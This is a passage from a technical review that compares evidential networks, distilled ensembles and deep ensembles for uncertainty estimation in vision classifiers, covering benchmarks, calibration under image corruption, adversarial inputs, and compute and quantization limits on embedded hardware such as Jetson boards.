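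This is the only repair that passed a direct test of the first question. When Shen and colleagues trained on samples of increasing size, the distilled network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily towards zero, unlike that of the standard evidential methods. The evidence is experimental; they sketch how a proof for large networks might go but leave the proof itself to future work.

The second question has a less comfortable answer, which the coin example can show. Take N tosses and compute the fraction of heads in random subsets that contain a share f of them. For large N, the variance of that fraction across subsets is

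$$\frac{1-f}{f} \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

where p is the overall fraction of heads. The second factor is the variance one would see across fresh sets of N tosses. With f = 0.8 the first factor is 0.25, so the subsets show only half the correct standard deviation. For 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, that is 0.0023 instead of 0.0046. With f = 0.5 the two would match. Subsets of 80% vary too little because any two of them share most of their data.

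The share f is therefore another constant chosen by hand that affects the size of the reported uncertainty. It is less harmful than λ, because the variance still falls in proportion to 1/N whatever f is, and a developer can in principle correct for the known factor. Real networks also vary for other reasons, such as their starting weights, so the exact factor of one half won't apply to them.

Shen and colleagues also tried 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 teachers, and detection of unfamiliar images improved with more of them, especially on the harder CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that a small group of teachers gives a less accurate estimate of how much predictions vary. If the teachers' predictions follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from five of them is typically off by about 35%, and one estimated from 100 by about 7%. The student can average out some of this error across similar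 images, but not an error that the same five teachers make on all of them.

The deployed network still needs only one forward pass per image, so almost all the extra computation is in training. Training 100 classifiers, each on 80% of the data, takes about 80 times the computation of one ordinary run with the same number of epochs, and the student must then be trained as well. The developer would have to repeat the whole process after changing the camera or adding a new vehicle type.

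### What the student can lose

A student can match its teachers on the training images and still differ from them on other images. Shen and colleagues compute their distillation loss only on training images. If 100 vehicle classifiers were shown a boat, they might disagree sharply, and their disagreement would be a useful warning. But the student was not trained on its teachers' outputs for boats, so its own output for a boat depends on how it extrapolates, as it does for an evidential network trained on labels.

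Distillation needs no labels, so a developer could partly address this problem by adding unlabelled images of harbours, farmland or wrecked vehicles and training the student on the teachers' predictions for them. This would extend the student's imitation of the teachers to those scenes, but not to anything outside the added collection. The student would also copy any mistakes the teachers share.

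The teachers may also agree more on the training images than on new images of the same kind. On average, each training image appears in 80 of the 100 subsets, so most teachers learned its label directly and will tend to agree on it. A student trained only on the teachers' outputs for these images could then underestimate uncertainty on new ones. Running the teachers on images that none of them trained on would avoid this.

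Finally, a Dirichlet distribution can't record every pattern of disagreement. Once its mean is fixed, the single number S determines the variance of every class:

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_k) = \frac{\bar p_k\,(1 - \bar p_k)}{S + 1}$$

Suppose all the teachers give car a probability of exactly 10% but disagree widely over truck and tank. No Dirichlet distribution can fix the probability of car while leaving the other two uncertain, so the student has to overstate the uncertainty about car, understate the uncertainty about truck and tank, or do both.

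Shen and colleagues did not measure how much these losses matter. They found that distilled networks mostly beat other evidential networks at detection, but they did not compare the distilled networks with the 100 teachers. A developer who has already trained the teachers could make that comparison with little extra work by running the teachers and the student on the same unfamiliar images before discarding the teachers.

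## Evidential networks and ensembles when conditions shift

The case for distilling an ensemble depends on ensembles estimating uncertainty better than evidential networks do, especially when conditions change. Estimating uncertainty involves three separate tasks. A vehicle classifier should give a high uncertainty score to an image of a boat. Its probabilities for a truck in fog should stay calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. Its uncertainty should also be higher on the images it gets wrong than on those it gets right.

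On the first task, ordinary ensembles have beaten the 2018 evidential classifier on both large and small photographs. On the second, calibration on degraded images, the evidence is mostly about ensembles and is unfavorable to them. On the third, evidential networks sometimes rank their own mistakes better than other methods do, but they tend to make more mistakes.

Part of the reputation of ensembles comes from a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), ensembles in that study stayed calibrated when the input data shifted, while methods that recalibrate a trained network fell short.

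### Unfamiliar classes

Shen and colleagues compared evidential classifiers with distilled ensembles on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They used two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet-18, and averaged results over five runs. They tested on the same four collections as in their experiments with λ: house numbers, clothing, everyday objects (TinyImageNet) and altered versions of the familiar test images.

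The table gives the AUROC of the 2018 classifier and of EnD², which distils an ensemble (here, of 100 networks) into one evidential network.

| Familiar images | Test collection | 2018 classifier, mutual information | EnD², mutual information | 2018 classifier, differential entropy | EnD², differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clothing | 90.3 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.4 |
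| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86.3 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 68.7 | 78.1 | 68.2 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clothing | 74.8 | 79.6 | 74.4 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 73.7 | 76.6 | 73.5 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Altered CIFAR-100 | 50.5 | 68.4 | 49.9 | 73.4 |

The two perform about the same with ten classes. On house numbers, the evidential classifier is ahead by mutual information and behind by differential entropy, but both gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the averages. Belief matching, an evidential method that does not learn from other networks, averages 94.3 over the four CIFAR-10 rows by mutual information, compared with 93.3 for EnD².

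With 100 classes, the distilled ensemble leads in every row, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the score. The ensemble averages 75.7 with mutual information and 80.9 with differential entropy, while the evidential classifier stays at about 67 with both. A developer who compared the two methods by mutual information alone would see little more than half of the gap found with differential entropy.

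Two features of the experiment make the CIFAR-100 rows harder to interpret. The base network passes only 12 numbers per image to the layers that compute the Dirichlet parameters, which is not much for telling 100 classes apart. The 2018 classifier was also right on only 62.9% of the test images, whereas Pandey and colleagues reached 75.8% on the same data with an evidential ResNet-18. The TinyImageNet rows have a different problem, because the collection includes cats and dogs, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, and a detector that correctly treats those photographs as familiar is scored as wrong.

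The comparison also leaves out the 100 teachers. Hofman and colleagues did test full ensembles, with ten members each, against evidential networks in the probly benchmark, and averaged three runs. For ImageNet, they separated unfamiliar photographs that resemble the known classes from those that look quite different, such as close-ups of textures. NINCO, one of the collections of similar images, avoids the overlap problem because its creators inspected all 5,879 photographs by hand to make sure none shows an ImageNet class.

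| Method | ImageNet, similar classes | ImageNet, distant classes | CIFAR-10, similar classes | CIFAR-10, distant classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 77.7 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 78.3 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| 2018 evidential classifier | 73.5 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Posterior network | 54.7 | 56.4 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The ensemble beats the evidential classifier in every column, by 3.8 to 7.7 points, which is the best direct support for the critics' claim. But the evidential classifier also does worse than one ordinary network, so running one network instead of ten only partly explains its deficit. In one ImageNet column, it trails the ordinary network by more than the ordinary network trails the ensemble, and in the other by nearly as much. On CIFAR-10's distant classes, however, the evidential classifier's results varied by about 2 points between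 runs, which is roughly how far it trails the ordinary network there.

The ensemble's advantage over one network shrinks to only 0.6 points on ImageNet's similar classes. For a vehicle classifier, the equivalent would be an image of a new model of armoured carrier rather than a boat.

Published results for ensembles also depend on the score used to measure uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues applied a different measure, the credal wrapper, to the same ten networks without retraining them. It records the lowest and highest probability that any of the ten gives to each class, and measures how much the entropy can vary within those limits. This raised the AUROC from 92.8 to 95.2 on CIFAR-10's distant classes and from 78.3 to 80.0 on ImageNet's similar classes.

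### Degraded images

When fog or blur degrades an image of a familiar scene, a network may have to do two different things: detect that the image is unusual and lower its confidence score by the right amount.

The last row for each data set in the table from Shen and colleagues measures how well each method detects altered images. The evidential classifier separated altered CIFAR-10 images from clean ones almost perfectly, scoring 98.7 and beating the distilled ensemble. On CIFAR-100 it scored 50.5, no better than guessing, with a standard error of nearly 7 points over the five runs. The distilled ensemble also fell, to 68.4. The alterations included shuffled pixels, which no camera would produce, so these results are weak evidence of how either method would handle weather.

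Distillation alone doesn't guarantee the better result. The S2D method, whose teacher is a single network with dropout, scored 31.6 on altered CIFAR-100, meaning it usually rated the altered images as less uncertain than the clean ones. Among the evidential methods that learn without teachers, a prior network had the best mutual-information score, 72.9. It had an advantage over the others because it trained on TinyImageNet photographs as examples of unfamiliar images, but this extra data did not reliably put it ahead. It scored only 61.6 at recognising TinyImageNet test photographs as unfamiliar, well below the 73.7 of the 2018 classifier, which had never seen that collection.

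Mucsányi and colleagues used more realistic damage, altering ImageNet photographs with a standard set of corruptions that includes noise, blur and simulated fog, snow and frost. They chose the second of five severity levels, which lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 27%. Among the methods that output or sample a second-order distribution, a shallow ensemble, in which several output layers share one network, was the best at telling damaged photographs from clean ones. It beat the 2018 evidential classifier, the posterior network and the full deep ensemble.

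That ranking also depends on the score used. Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of turning each second-order distribution into a number, and reported the best. When they used the shallow ensemble's dedicated epistemic score instead, it did no better than an ordinary network. The method that came first overall, based on the Mahalanobis distance, had trained on the same corruptions as the test, at the same severity. It lost its advantage when the test moved to the third severity level.

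The same study shows why a system should not rely on separate aleatoric and epistemic scores to explain why an image is difficult. For every second-order method, the two scores ranked ImageNet photographs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rare in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. An operator who sees both scores rise can't tell from them whether fog is obscuring a truck or the vehicle is of a type that was not in the training data.

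#### Calibration under damage

An ensemble that can detect damaged images may still give badly wrong probabilities for them. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested four methods on CIFAR-10 images at the most severe level of corruption: a single ResNet-18, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, and BatchEnsemble, which builds its members from largely shared weights. The deep ensemble was the most accurate and best calibrated, but it classified only 57.5% of the images correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 20.6 percentage points on average. If it was overconfident throughout, as networks usually are on damaged images, its average confidence was about 78%.

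Researchers disagree about how much ensembles help calibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites studies in which ensembles improved calibration under shift, and others showing that an ensemble can be worse calibrated than its members. A small calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose five classifiers choose between truck and tank, each assigns 80% probability to its choice, and the ensemble averages their probabilities.

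| Situation | Each classifier is right | The ensemble is right | The ensemble's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images, independent mistakes | 80% | 94% | 69% |
| Degraded images, independent mistakes | 60% | 68% | 62% |
| Degraded images, identical mistakes | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Averaging lowers the confidence whenever the members disagree. In the first row, the five classifiers are well calibrated, but the ensemble is underconfident. In the second, each classifier is overconfident by 20 points, and the ensemble is underconfident by about 6. In the third, the members never disagree, so the ensemble has the same calibration error as each member. Real ensembles fall somewhere between the last two rows, because networks trained on the same photographs tend to make many of the same mistakes in fog.

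Evidential networks lower their confidence differently, by flattening their class probabilities when evidence falls. How much they flatten depends on λ. Suppose a ten-class network produces the theoretically ideal amount of evidence for a clear picture of a truck, and fog then removes 90% of it. With λ at 0.01, the evidence falls from 100 to 10 and the truck probability from 92% to 55%. With λ at 0.0001, the evidence falls from 10,000 to 1,000, but the probability falls only from 99.9% to 99.1%. Shen and colleagues found the lower setting best for detecting unusual images, so tuning a network as a detector may leave its probabilities almost unchanged in bad weather. At either setting, no part of the loss function makes the drop in evidence match the drop in accuracy.

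A low calibration error can also mislead when accuracy has collapsed. Pandey and colleagues trained an evidential classifier on CIFAR-100 with a strong penalty on evidence for wrong classes. Its calibration error on clean images was only 1.6%, but it classified only 34.3% of them correctly and gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes for many of them. Its low confidence matched its low accuracy, so it was well calibrated but of little use. With their correction for stalled learning, the network reached about 70% accuracy but had a calibration error of 26.4%, because its confidence was far below its accuracy.

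Another experiment by Pandey and colleagues suggests that an evidential score can work on degraded pictures if training includes the degradation. They adapted a system that restores poor-quality photographs of faces by choosing one of 1,024 learned image codes at each of 256 positions. Without the penalty, the evidential version was wrongly confident everywhere, with vacuity in a very narrow range near zero. With the penalty, low vacuity did indicate a better choice. They then blended the ten most favoured codes wherever vacuity was high, instead of using the top one, and the mean squared error fell from 456 to 404. The original system, without evidential outputs, scored 447. They did not compare this method with an ensemble, and the network had been trained on this kind of damage.

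### The network's own errors

Three groups have tested whether uncertainty is higher on wrong answers than on right ones, and their results appear to conflict. Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods, including deep ensembles, came within 1.4 points of an ordinary network's AUROC on ImageNet, while the 2018 evidential classifier and the posterior network were "considerably better". Shen and colleagues found that evidential classifiers and distilled ensembles performed almost equally. Hofman and colleagues ranked the evidential methods below an ordinary network.

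Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. AUROC compares a network's wrong answers with its own right ones and ignores how many wrong answers there are. Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 figures show how far AUROC and accuracy can diverge. In the table, Fisher-EDL is a later variant of the 2018 loss, and Bootstrap Distillation is the version of distillation whose teachers also differ in their training data.

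| Method | Accuracy | AUROC using entropy | AUROC using the top class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 classifier | 62.9% | 84.5 | 84.9 |
| Fisher-EDL | 55.9% | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| EnD² | 65.0% | 83.0 | 85.3 |
| Bootstrap Distillation | 65.4% | 83.2 | 85.7 |

Fisher-EDL ranks its errors best by either score but also makes the most errors, misclassifying 441 of 1,000 images compared with 350 for EnD². Even with perfect rankings, an operator would have to handle 441 images to remove every error from Fisher-EDL and 350 to remove every error from EnD². The 2018 classifier and EnD² also switch order between the last two columns. Both columns use first-order scores computed from the mean prediction, so the table does not test vacuity.

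A fairer measure for a system that can decline to answer is the accuracy of the answers it keeps, averaged over different refusal rates. When Mucsányi and colleagues switched to a measure of this kind, the evidential methods lost their advantage because they were less accurate to begin with. Hofman and colleagues also used such a measure. On ImageNet, the ensemble averaged 93.5%, the ordinary network 92.7%, the 2018 classifier 90.7% and the posterior network 87.9%. On CIFAR-10, all four were between 98.7% and 99.7%. The two benchmarks are therefore much closer to agreement than their headline results suggest, and both imply that a developer should compare the accuracy of the answers kept, not just how well each method ranks its answers by uncertainty.

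Evidential networks can still rank their predictions by confidence well enough to be useful. When Pandey and colleagues kept only the half of the CIFAR-100 test images on which their plain evidential network was most confident, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 96.5%. On the fifth where it was most confident, accuracy was 99.2%.

All of these tests used clean images of familiar classes, which are easy cases. Under severe corruption, the ensemble in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* misclassified 42.5% of images. Catching all of those errors would have meant referring at least 42.5% of images to a human, and in practice many more, whatever score the ensemble used.

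### How equal the comparisons are

Results for evidential networks depend unusually strongly on settings, which makes it hard to tell a weak method from a badly tuned one. Pandey and colleagues changed only the activation function that turns logits into evidence. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 19.5% with ReLU, the function used in the 2018 paper, and varied widely between runs. It rose to 95.2% with the exponential function. On TinyImageNet, accuracy was 33.1% with ReLU and 90.0% with the exponential. A benchmark that used ReLU on such networks would have tested a classifier that had barely learned its task.

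Hofman and colleagues used the exponential, but in another of their experiments the evidential network still seems to have failed to train. Their active learning benchmark averages a network's accuracy as the set of labelled examples grows. On a data set of capital letters, an ordinary network that picked its examples at random averaged 93.4%, a deep ensemble 96.0% and the evidential classifier 17.7%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 79.4%, 84.3% and 62.2%. Poor choices of examples can't explain the result on the letters, because it is far below random selection and the first 1,000 labels were drawn at random anyway. The network probably stopped learning, perhaps because it assigned no evidence to many of its training examples. If so, the result is a good reason to worry about the method's fragility, but weak grounds for judging the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

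The ImageNet comparison has a milder version of the same problem. All its networks started from published weights from ordinary training, then trained for another 20 epochs. The evidential network had to learn a new kind of output in that time, while an ordinary classifier only had to continue its earlier training. The shared starting weights probably held back the ensemble too, because they gave its networks less opportunity to differ.

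Mucsányi and colleagues went furthest to treat the methods equally. They tuned each one on separate validation images, chose when to stop training in the same way, and ran the best version with five random seeds. Even after this tuning, their evidential classifiers were less accurate than the alternatives, but they led at ranking errors. That lead is the most favourable result for evidential networks in any of these comparisons.

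Some of the researchers who ran the tests had a position to defend. Shen and colleagues were proposing Bootstrap Distillation, and the probly team includes Hüllermeier, who co-wrote several of the theoretical critiques. On the other side, Pandey and colleagues were promoting their own evidential loss. These interests don't invalidate the results, and the probly team has published its code and settings, so a defender of evidential networks could rerun the benchmark with better settings.

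A distant vehicle may occupy no more of a frame than the 32 by 32 pixels of a CIFAR image, so the small size of those images matters less here than the kind of image. Digital fog on a colour photograph keeps the colours and textures that the network learned from, whereas a thermal camera or a radar produces a different sort of picture, with its own forms of noise. An ensemble's lead of a few points on ImageNet is a reason to test ensembles on thermal and radar data, but it isn't enough to predict the result.

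Ensembles have also performed poorly on other data. On the medical images mentioned earlier, an ensemble of five models detected unfamiliar images at close to chance level, although the evidential classifier did worse. For regression, *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* reports that an ensemble's prediction error was 69% larger than an evidential network's on one small data set.

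### Inputs altered on purpose

Weather can damage an image, but an opponent can look for the changes that most harm the network's output, and small changes are often enough to make a network misclassify an image. A system that relies on an uncertainty score would still have some protection if the score rose on such images.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) found that deliberately altering images made the uncertainty scores of classifiers with Dirichlet outputs unreliable for separating right answers from wrong ones, detecting the altered images, and telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The finding is more convincing because Charpentier had introduced posterior networks, one of the designs tested.

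Pandey and colleagues tested the regularizer's effect by training evidential classifiers on CIFAR-100 with different weights on the penalty for wrong evidence, then altering the test images with increasing strength. Accuracy fell as the alterations grew. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low throughout, so the network's uncertainty did not reflect its growing errors. With a heavy penalty, vacuity rose, but the network was less accurate even on unaltered images. A developer can thus get some warning of interference by giving up accuracy on ordinary images.

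The experiment probably overstates that protection. The alterations were designed to make the network's answer wrong, and any effect on vacuity was incidental. An opponent who knew that high vacuity sends an image to a human would have reason to keep it low as well. An opponent might instead raise vacuity on harmless images, which would flood the human reviewers with referrals.

Including altered images in training is a common defence, but the penalty interfered here too. When Pandey and colleagues tried it with two penalty weights, models trained with the standard evidential loss learned poorly from the altered images. Adding their correction for stalled learning gave what they describe as decent accuracy.

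The test did not include an ensemble, so it is unclear whether one would have held up better. An ensemble's members can disagree about an altered image, which would signal that the prediction may be wrong. But alterations that fool one network often fool others trained on the same data, and then all the members would give the same wrong answer with the same confidence.

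## Computing cost and the alternatives on embedded hardware

An ensemble that gives better uncertainty estimates than an evidential network still has to fit on the hardware. *ELLIPSE* (2026), which uses evidential learning to plan a robot's path, makes the usual objection that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are too slow for real-time robotics. Measurements show that this is often true. But evidential networks are not the only methods that need just about one forward pass, and some of the others need no evidential loss.

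### Weight, power, heat and memory

Weight limits which computer a drone can carry. Many research drones use Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers with a graphics processor. *VLA-AN* (2025) calls the Jetson Thor too heavy for small drones and uses the Orin NX instead, which added about 80 grams in all. *FlyPose* (2026) describes flying the larger AGX Orin, but on a quadcopter with a maximum take-off weight of 35 kg.

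The board's speed depends on its power limit. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) tested vehicle detectors on an Orin NX limited to 10 watts. The smallest took 22.9 milliseconds (ms) per image and the slowest took 86.6 ms. Running five copies of the smallest one after another would take about 115 ms per image and use five times the energy. At that speed, the board would process fewer than nine images a second.

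Nearly all of that energy becomes heat. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) recorded peak temperatures of 51 to 54 °C on an Orin Nano Super with fixed power and cooling. A sealed housing in a hot climate would shed heat more slowly, and processors slow down when they overheat.

On microcontrollers, the smallest processors, memory can be the first limit. In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) tested a board with 256 kilobytes of storage and a typical power draw of 25 milliwatts. An ensemble of small CIFAR-10 classifiers exceeded the board's memory by 1.9 kilobytes. *TCUQ* (2025) also reports that an ensemble did not fit on a small microcontroller. On a larger board, Ghanathe and Wilton's single-pass method took 47% less time than the ensemble, because a microcontroller has to run the ensemble's members one after another.

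### Measured costs and a frame budget

Sudhakar and colleagues provide the most useful measurements, because they ran an evidential network and its alternatives on the same board, an AGX Orin in its 30-watt mode. Their main depth network takes 27 ms and uses 138 megabytes (MB) without an uncertainty estimate. The table shows how much time and memory each method adds. The last column is for unfamiliar indoor scenes, and lower values in it are better.

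| Method | Extra energy per image (millijoules) | Extra memory (MB) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian network | 10 | 0.01 | 4.10 |
| Evidential network | 30 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| BatchEnsemble of ten | 1,580 | 2 | 2.15 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 1,854 | 0.01 | 3.87 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 1,857 | 1,245 | 1.33 |

Dropout used as much energy as the ensemble and did little better than the plain Gaussian network. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) offers a likely reason: dropout is a crude way to represent alternative networks and often underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

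The nine extra members of the ensemble took 252 ms, or 28 ms each, so running them on the same chip saved no time. Five passes would therefore take 27 + 4 × 28 = 139 ms. FastDepth, a smaller network in the same tests, takes 12 ms for one pass and would take about 62 ms for five. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 ms.

| Network | Passes | Time per frame (ms) | Left at 30 frames a second (ms) | Left at 10 frames a second (ms) |
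|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main depth network | 1 | 27 | 6 | 73 |
| Main depth network | 5 | 139 | none, 106 over | none, 39 over |
| FastDepth | 1 | 12 | 21 | 88 |
| FastDepth | 5 | 62 | none, 29 over | 38 |

The evidential outputs also add a little time. Sudhakar and colleagues do not report how much, but 30 millijoules at the power they measured for the Gaussian network implies roughly 4 or 5 ms, which would use most of the 6 ms left in the first row. The extra computation is close to zero for a classifier, which produces one set of these outputs per image rather than one per pixel as a depth network does.

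The remaining time also has to cover preparing the image, cleaning up the network's output and tracking objects between frames. In *Development and Testing for Perception Based Autonomous Landing of a Long-Range QuadPlane* (2025), a landing system on an Orin Nano spent 8.5 ms preparing the image, 19.1 ms running the network and 5.1 ms processing its output. With a single pass through the network, these steps took 32.7 ms, the full time available for a frame.

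Other programs running on the same chip can slow a network down. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026) tested a network that locates a drone from camera images. The network took 180 ms per estimate when it ran alone on an Orin NX and 210 ms when the flight controller ran on the same board. Running several copies in parallel produced more estimates per second, but each estimate took longer.

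Some systems have time for a second network pass but not for five. The drone planner in *RiskFly* (2026) updates its plan 50 times a second, so each update must finish within 20 ms. On an Orin NX, the whole system takes 9.3 ms, including 5.9 ms for the network. A second pass would bring the total to 15.3 ms, and a third would bring it to 21.2 ms. On the slower RK3588 board, the system takes 14 ms, and even a second pass would exceed the limit.

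Optimising a network's software can save about as much time as cutting an ensemble from five members to one. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, a fruit detector took about 29 ms per image in PyTorch, a common research framework. TensorRT, Nvidia's tool for compiling a network for a particular chip, cut this to 6.2 ms using 16-bit numbers. Five compiled passes would take 31 ms, about the same as one uncompiled pass. Comparing an optimised evidential network with an unoptimised ensemble would therefore exaggerate how much time the evidential method saves.

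A designer can also run the network less often. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a traffic-sign system that updates its tracker on every frame but runs the network only every few frames. If the depth network above ran on every fifth frame, it would have 167 ms, enough for five passes, but its output would still arrive 139 ms after the frame it describes. A munition closing at 200 metres a second travels 28 metres in that time, compared with 5.4 metres during a single pass. A ground vehicle moves more slowly and can carry a larger, better-cooled computer, so an ensemble is more realistic there.

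The camera may cause more delay than either method. In *FlyPose*, frames reached the computer about 300 ms after the event they showed, while the neural network took under 20 ms to run.

### Alternatives that need about one pass

A developer pays for training once per version of the model, but pays for memory on every device and for passes on every frame.

| Method | Training | Weights on the device | Passes per frame |
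|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with energy score | 1 run | 1 network | 1 |
| Evidential network | 1 run, plus runs to choose λ | 1 network | 1 |
| Distilled ensemble | Many teachers, then the student | 1 network | 1 |
| Packed ensemble | 1 run | About 1 network | About 1 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 1 run | Slightly more than 1 network | Slightly more than 1 |
| BatchEnsemble of four | 1 run | Slightly more than 1 network | 4 |
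| Feature distance | 1 run, plus a pass over the training images | 1 network and a table of statistics | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 runs | 5 networks | 5 |

An energy score requires the least computation, because it adds almost none to what an ordinary classifier already needs. However, it may need outliers in training, as it did on the apple-leaf photographs.

A distilled ensemble needs the same computing resources on the device as an evidential network, and it detected unfamiliar images better when there were 100 classes. However, a very small student network may lack the capacity to imitate its teachers well. Ghanathe and Wilton tested HYDRA, a single network with several small output heads, each trained to imitate one member of an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 6.9%, compared with 4.9% for an ordinary network and 1.5% for a full ensemble. They suggest that HYDRA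 needs larger heads, which would use up the memory it is meant to save.

#### Ensembles with shared layers

BatchEnsemble shares weights among its members but still runs the whole network once for each member. A packed ensemble instead divides one network into several narrow ones that run side by side. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) reports 23.3 billion arithmetic operations for one network, 23.4 billion for a packed ensemble, 93.1 billion each for BatchEnsemble and a deep ensemble, and 232.7 billion for dropout. A packed ensemble may still run more slowly than its operation count suggests, because graphics processors often handle many narrow layers less efficiently than one wide layer. A tiny network also has little width to divide.

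A last-layer ensemble runs most of the network once and repeats only the end. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) applies this to object detection in street scenes, with several groups of outputs sharing the same image features. A single detector took 10.7 ms, the shared version 18.4 ms and a deep ensemble 53.4 ms. In clear weather, the shared version scored 18.8 on a combined measure of detection and uncertainty, close to the ensemble's 19.3 and twice the single detector's 9.4. The gap between the shared version and the ensemble was larger in simulated fog. Calibration error there was 17.1% for the single detector, 14.4% for the shared version and 12.1% for the ensemble, so the shared version achieved only about half of the ensemble's improvement.

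Ghanathe and Wilton designed a version for microcontrollers. During training, extra outputs attached to the early layers help make the final outputs differ from one another. The developer removes the extra outputs before deployment. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the method's AUROC was 91, compared with 88 for an ordinary network and 92 for an ensemble. The method also beat a posterior network on every calibration measure they report.

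*Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed and Hefenbrock, 2024) describes an ensemble whose members share everything except their normalization layers. The paper reports that this reduces time and memory by a factor of up to the number of members, but Ghanathe and Wilton point out that the method needs specialised hardware.

All these designs are vulnerable to feature collapse. If it happens in the shared layers, every member can give the same wrong answer in cases where fully separate networks might have disagreed.

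#### Distances between features

A feature-distance score such as the Mahalanobis distance uses the features from just before a network's final layer and corrects for how they vary together. For a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 of these features, the correction takes about 4.2 million multiplications, compared with roughly 4 billion for the network itself. The table of statistics used for the correction takes up about 17 MB in 32-bit numbers. A Jetson can easily hold that, but a small microcontroller could only store a table for a few dozen features.

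Distance scores did well in some of the tests described earlier, but feature collapse limits them too.

Some methods train the network to make its distances more informative. One of them, DUQ, uses a single model and came close to ensembles in Hofman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 active learning test. But Ghanathe and Wilton note that DUQ can multiply the number of parameters in a small ResNet by ten. A related method, DDU, adds fewer parameters but depends on residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that some small networks lack.

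### Lower precision and fewer weights

Engineers usually shrink a network before deploying it. Quantization stores the network's numbers in fewer bits, often 8 instead of 32, and pruning removes weights that seem unimportant. No published study appears to have measured how either affects an evidential network's outputs. Lyu and Zhang, in *On the Impact of Weight Quantization on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, call the effect of quantization on uncertainty "largely unexplored" even for networks in general. They found that quantizing the weights increased uncertainty significantly.

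If a network takes the exponential of each logit as evidence, an error of d in the logit multiplies the evidence by $e^d$. Suppose the logits span a range of 25. Using 8 bits gives 256 levels, so rounding moves a logit by at most 0.05 and changes the evidence by at most about 5%. Using 4 bits gives only 16 levels, and rounding can change the evidence by a factor of 2.3.

Rounding in earlier layers could also shift all the logits by the same amount. This would not change which class scores highest, so an accuracy test would not reveal it. Suppose a ten-class network assigns 100 units of evidence to a clear image of a truck, and conversion lowers every logit by 0.5. The evidence falls to 61 and vacuity rises from 0.09 to 0.14. A system that refers images with a vacuity above 0.12 to a human would have accepted this image before conversion but would refer it afterwards.

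Storing the evidence itself in 8 bits is riskier. If 255 equal steps have to cover evidence from 0 to 10,000, each step is 39 units, and anything below about 20 becomes zero. An image with 15 units of evidence would go from a vacuity of 0.4 to 1, the same as an image with no evidence, so the differences between the most doubtful images would be lost. Standard 16-bit floating-point numbers cannot exceed 65,504, so the exponential of any logit above 11.1 overflows. Computing this last step in 32 bits avoids both problems and adds almost no overhead to a classifier.

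Results from ordinary networks suggest that accuracy on familiar images is a poor check:

- *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) converted four image classifiers to 8 bits. ResNet-50 fell from 73.0% to 66.5% accuracy. Wide ResNet-50 lost only one or two points of accuracy, but its AUROC fell by about 8%, so its scores ranked images less well.
- *Recti-Q* (2026) found that 4-bit weights preserved accuracy on standard tests but cost one network more than four points on sketches, which it had not seen in training.
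- In *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026), 8-bit conversion cut a bird classifier's accuracy to about 16%. Retraining with the rounding built in restored it to 89%, but that version ran more slowly than the 16-bit one.

Quantization can sometimes preserve or even improve uncertainty estimates. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that it improved calibration in some models that combine images and text and worsened it in others, depending on their training data. *On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) found that Bayesian networks could still quantify their uncertainty with 8-bit weights and 7-bit intermediate values. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) reports similar success down to 4 bits on a small image test. Bayesian networks average over many sampled sets of weights, which may cancel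 some of the rounding error. An evidential network computes its uncertainty in a single pass, so it lacks this averaging.

Pruning carries a different risk because many pruning methods remove the smallest weights first. If Rabinowitz and colleagues are right about what small weights suppress, this could delete the features that help recognise an unknown object, without lowering accuracy on known vehicles. A developer should run the original and converted networks on the same familiar and unfamiliar images, compare the evidence each produces, and set the handoff threshold on the converted version.

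### Running an ensemble on selected frames

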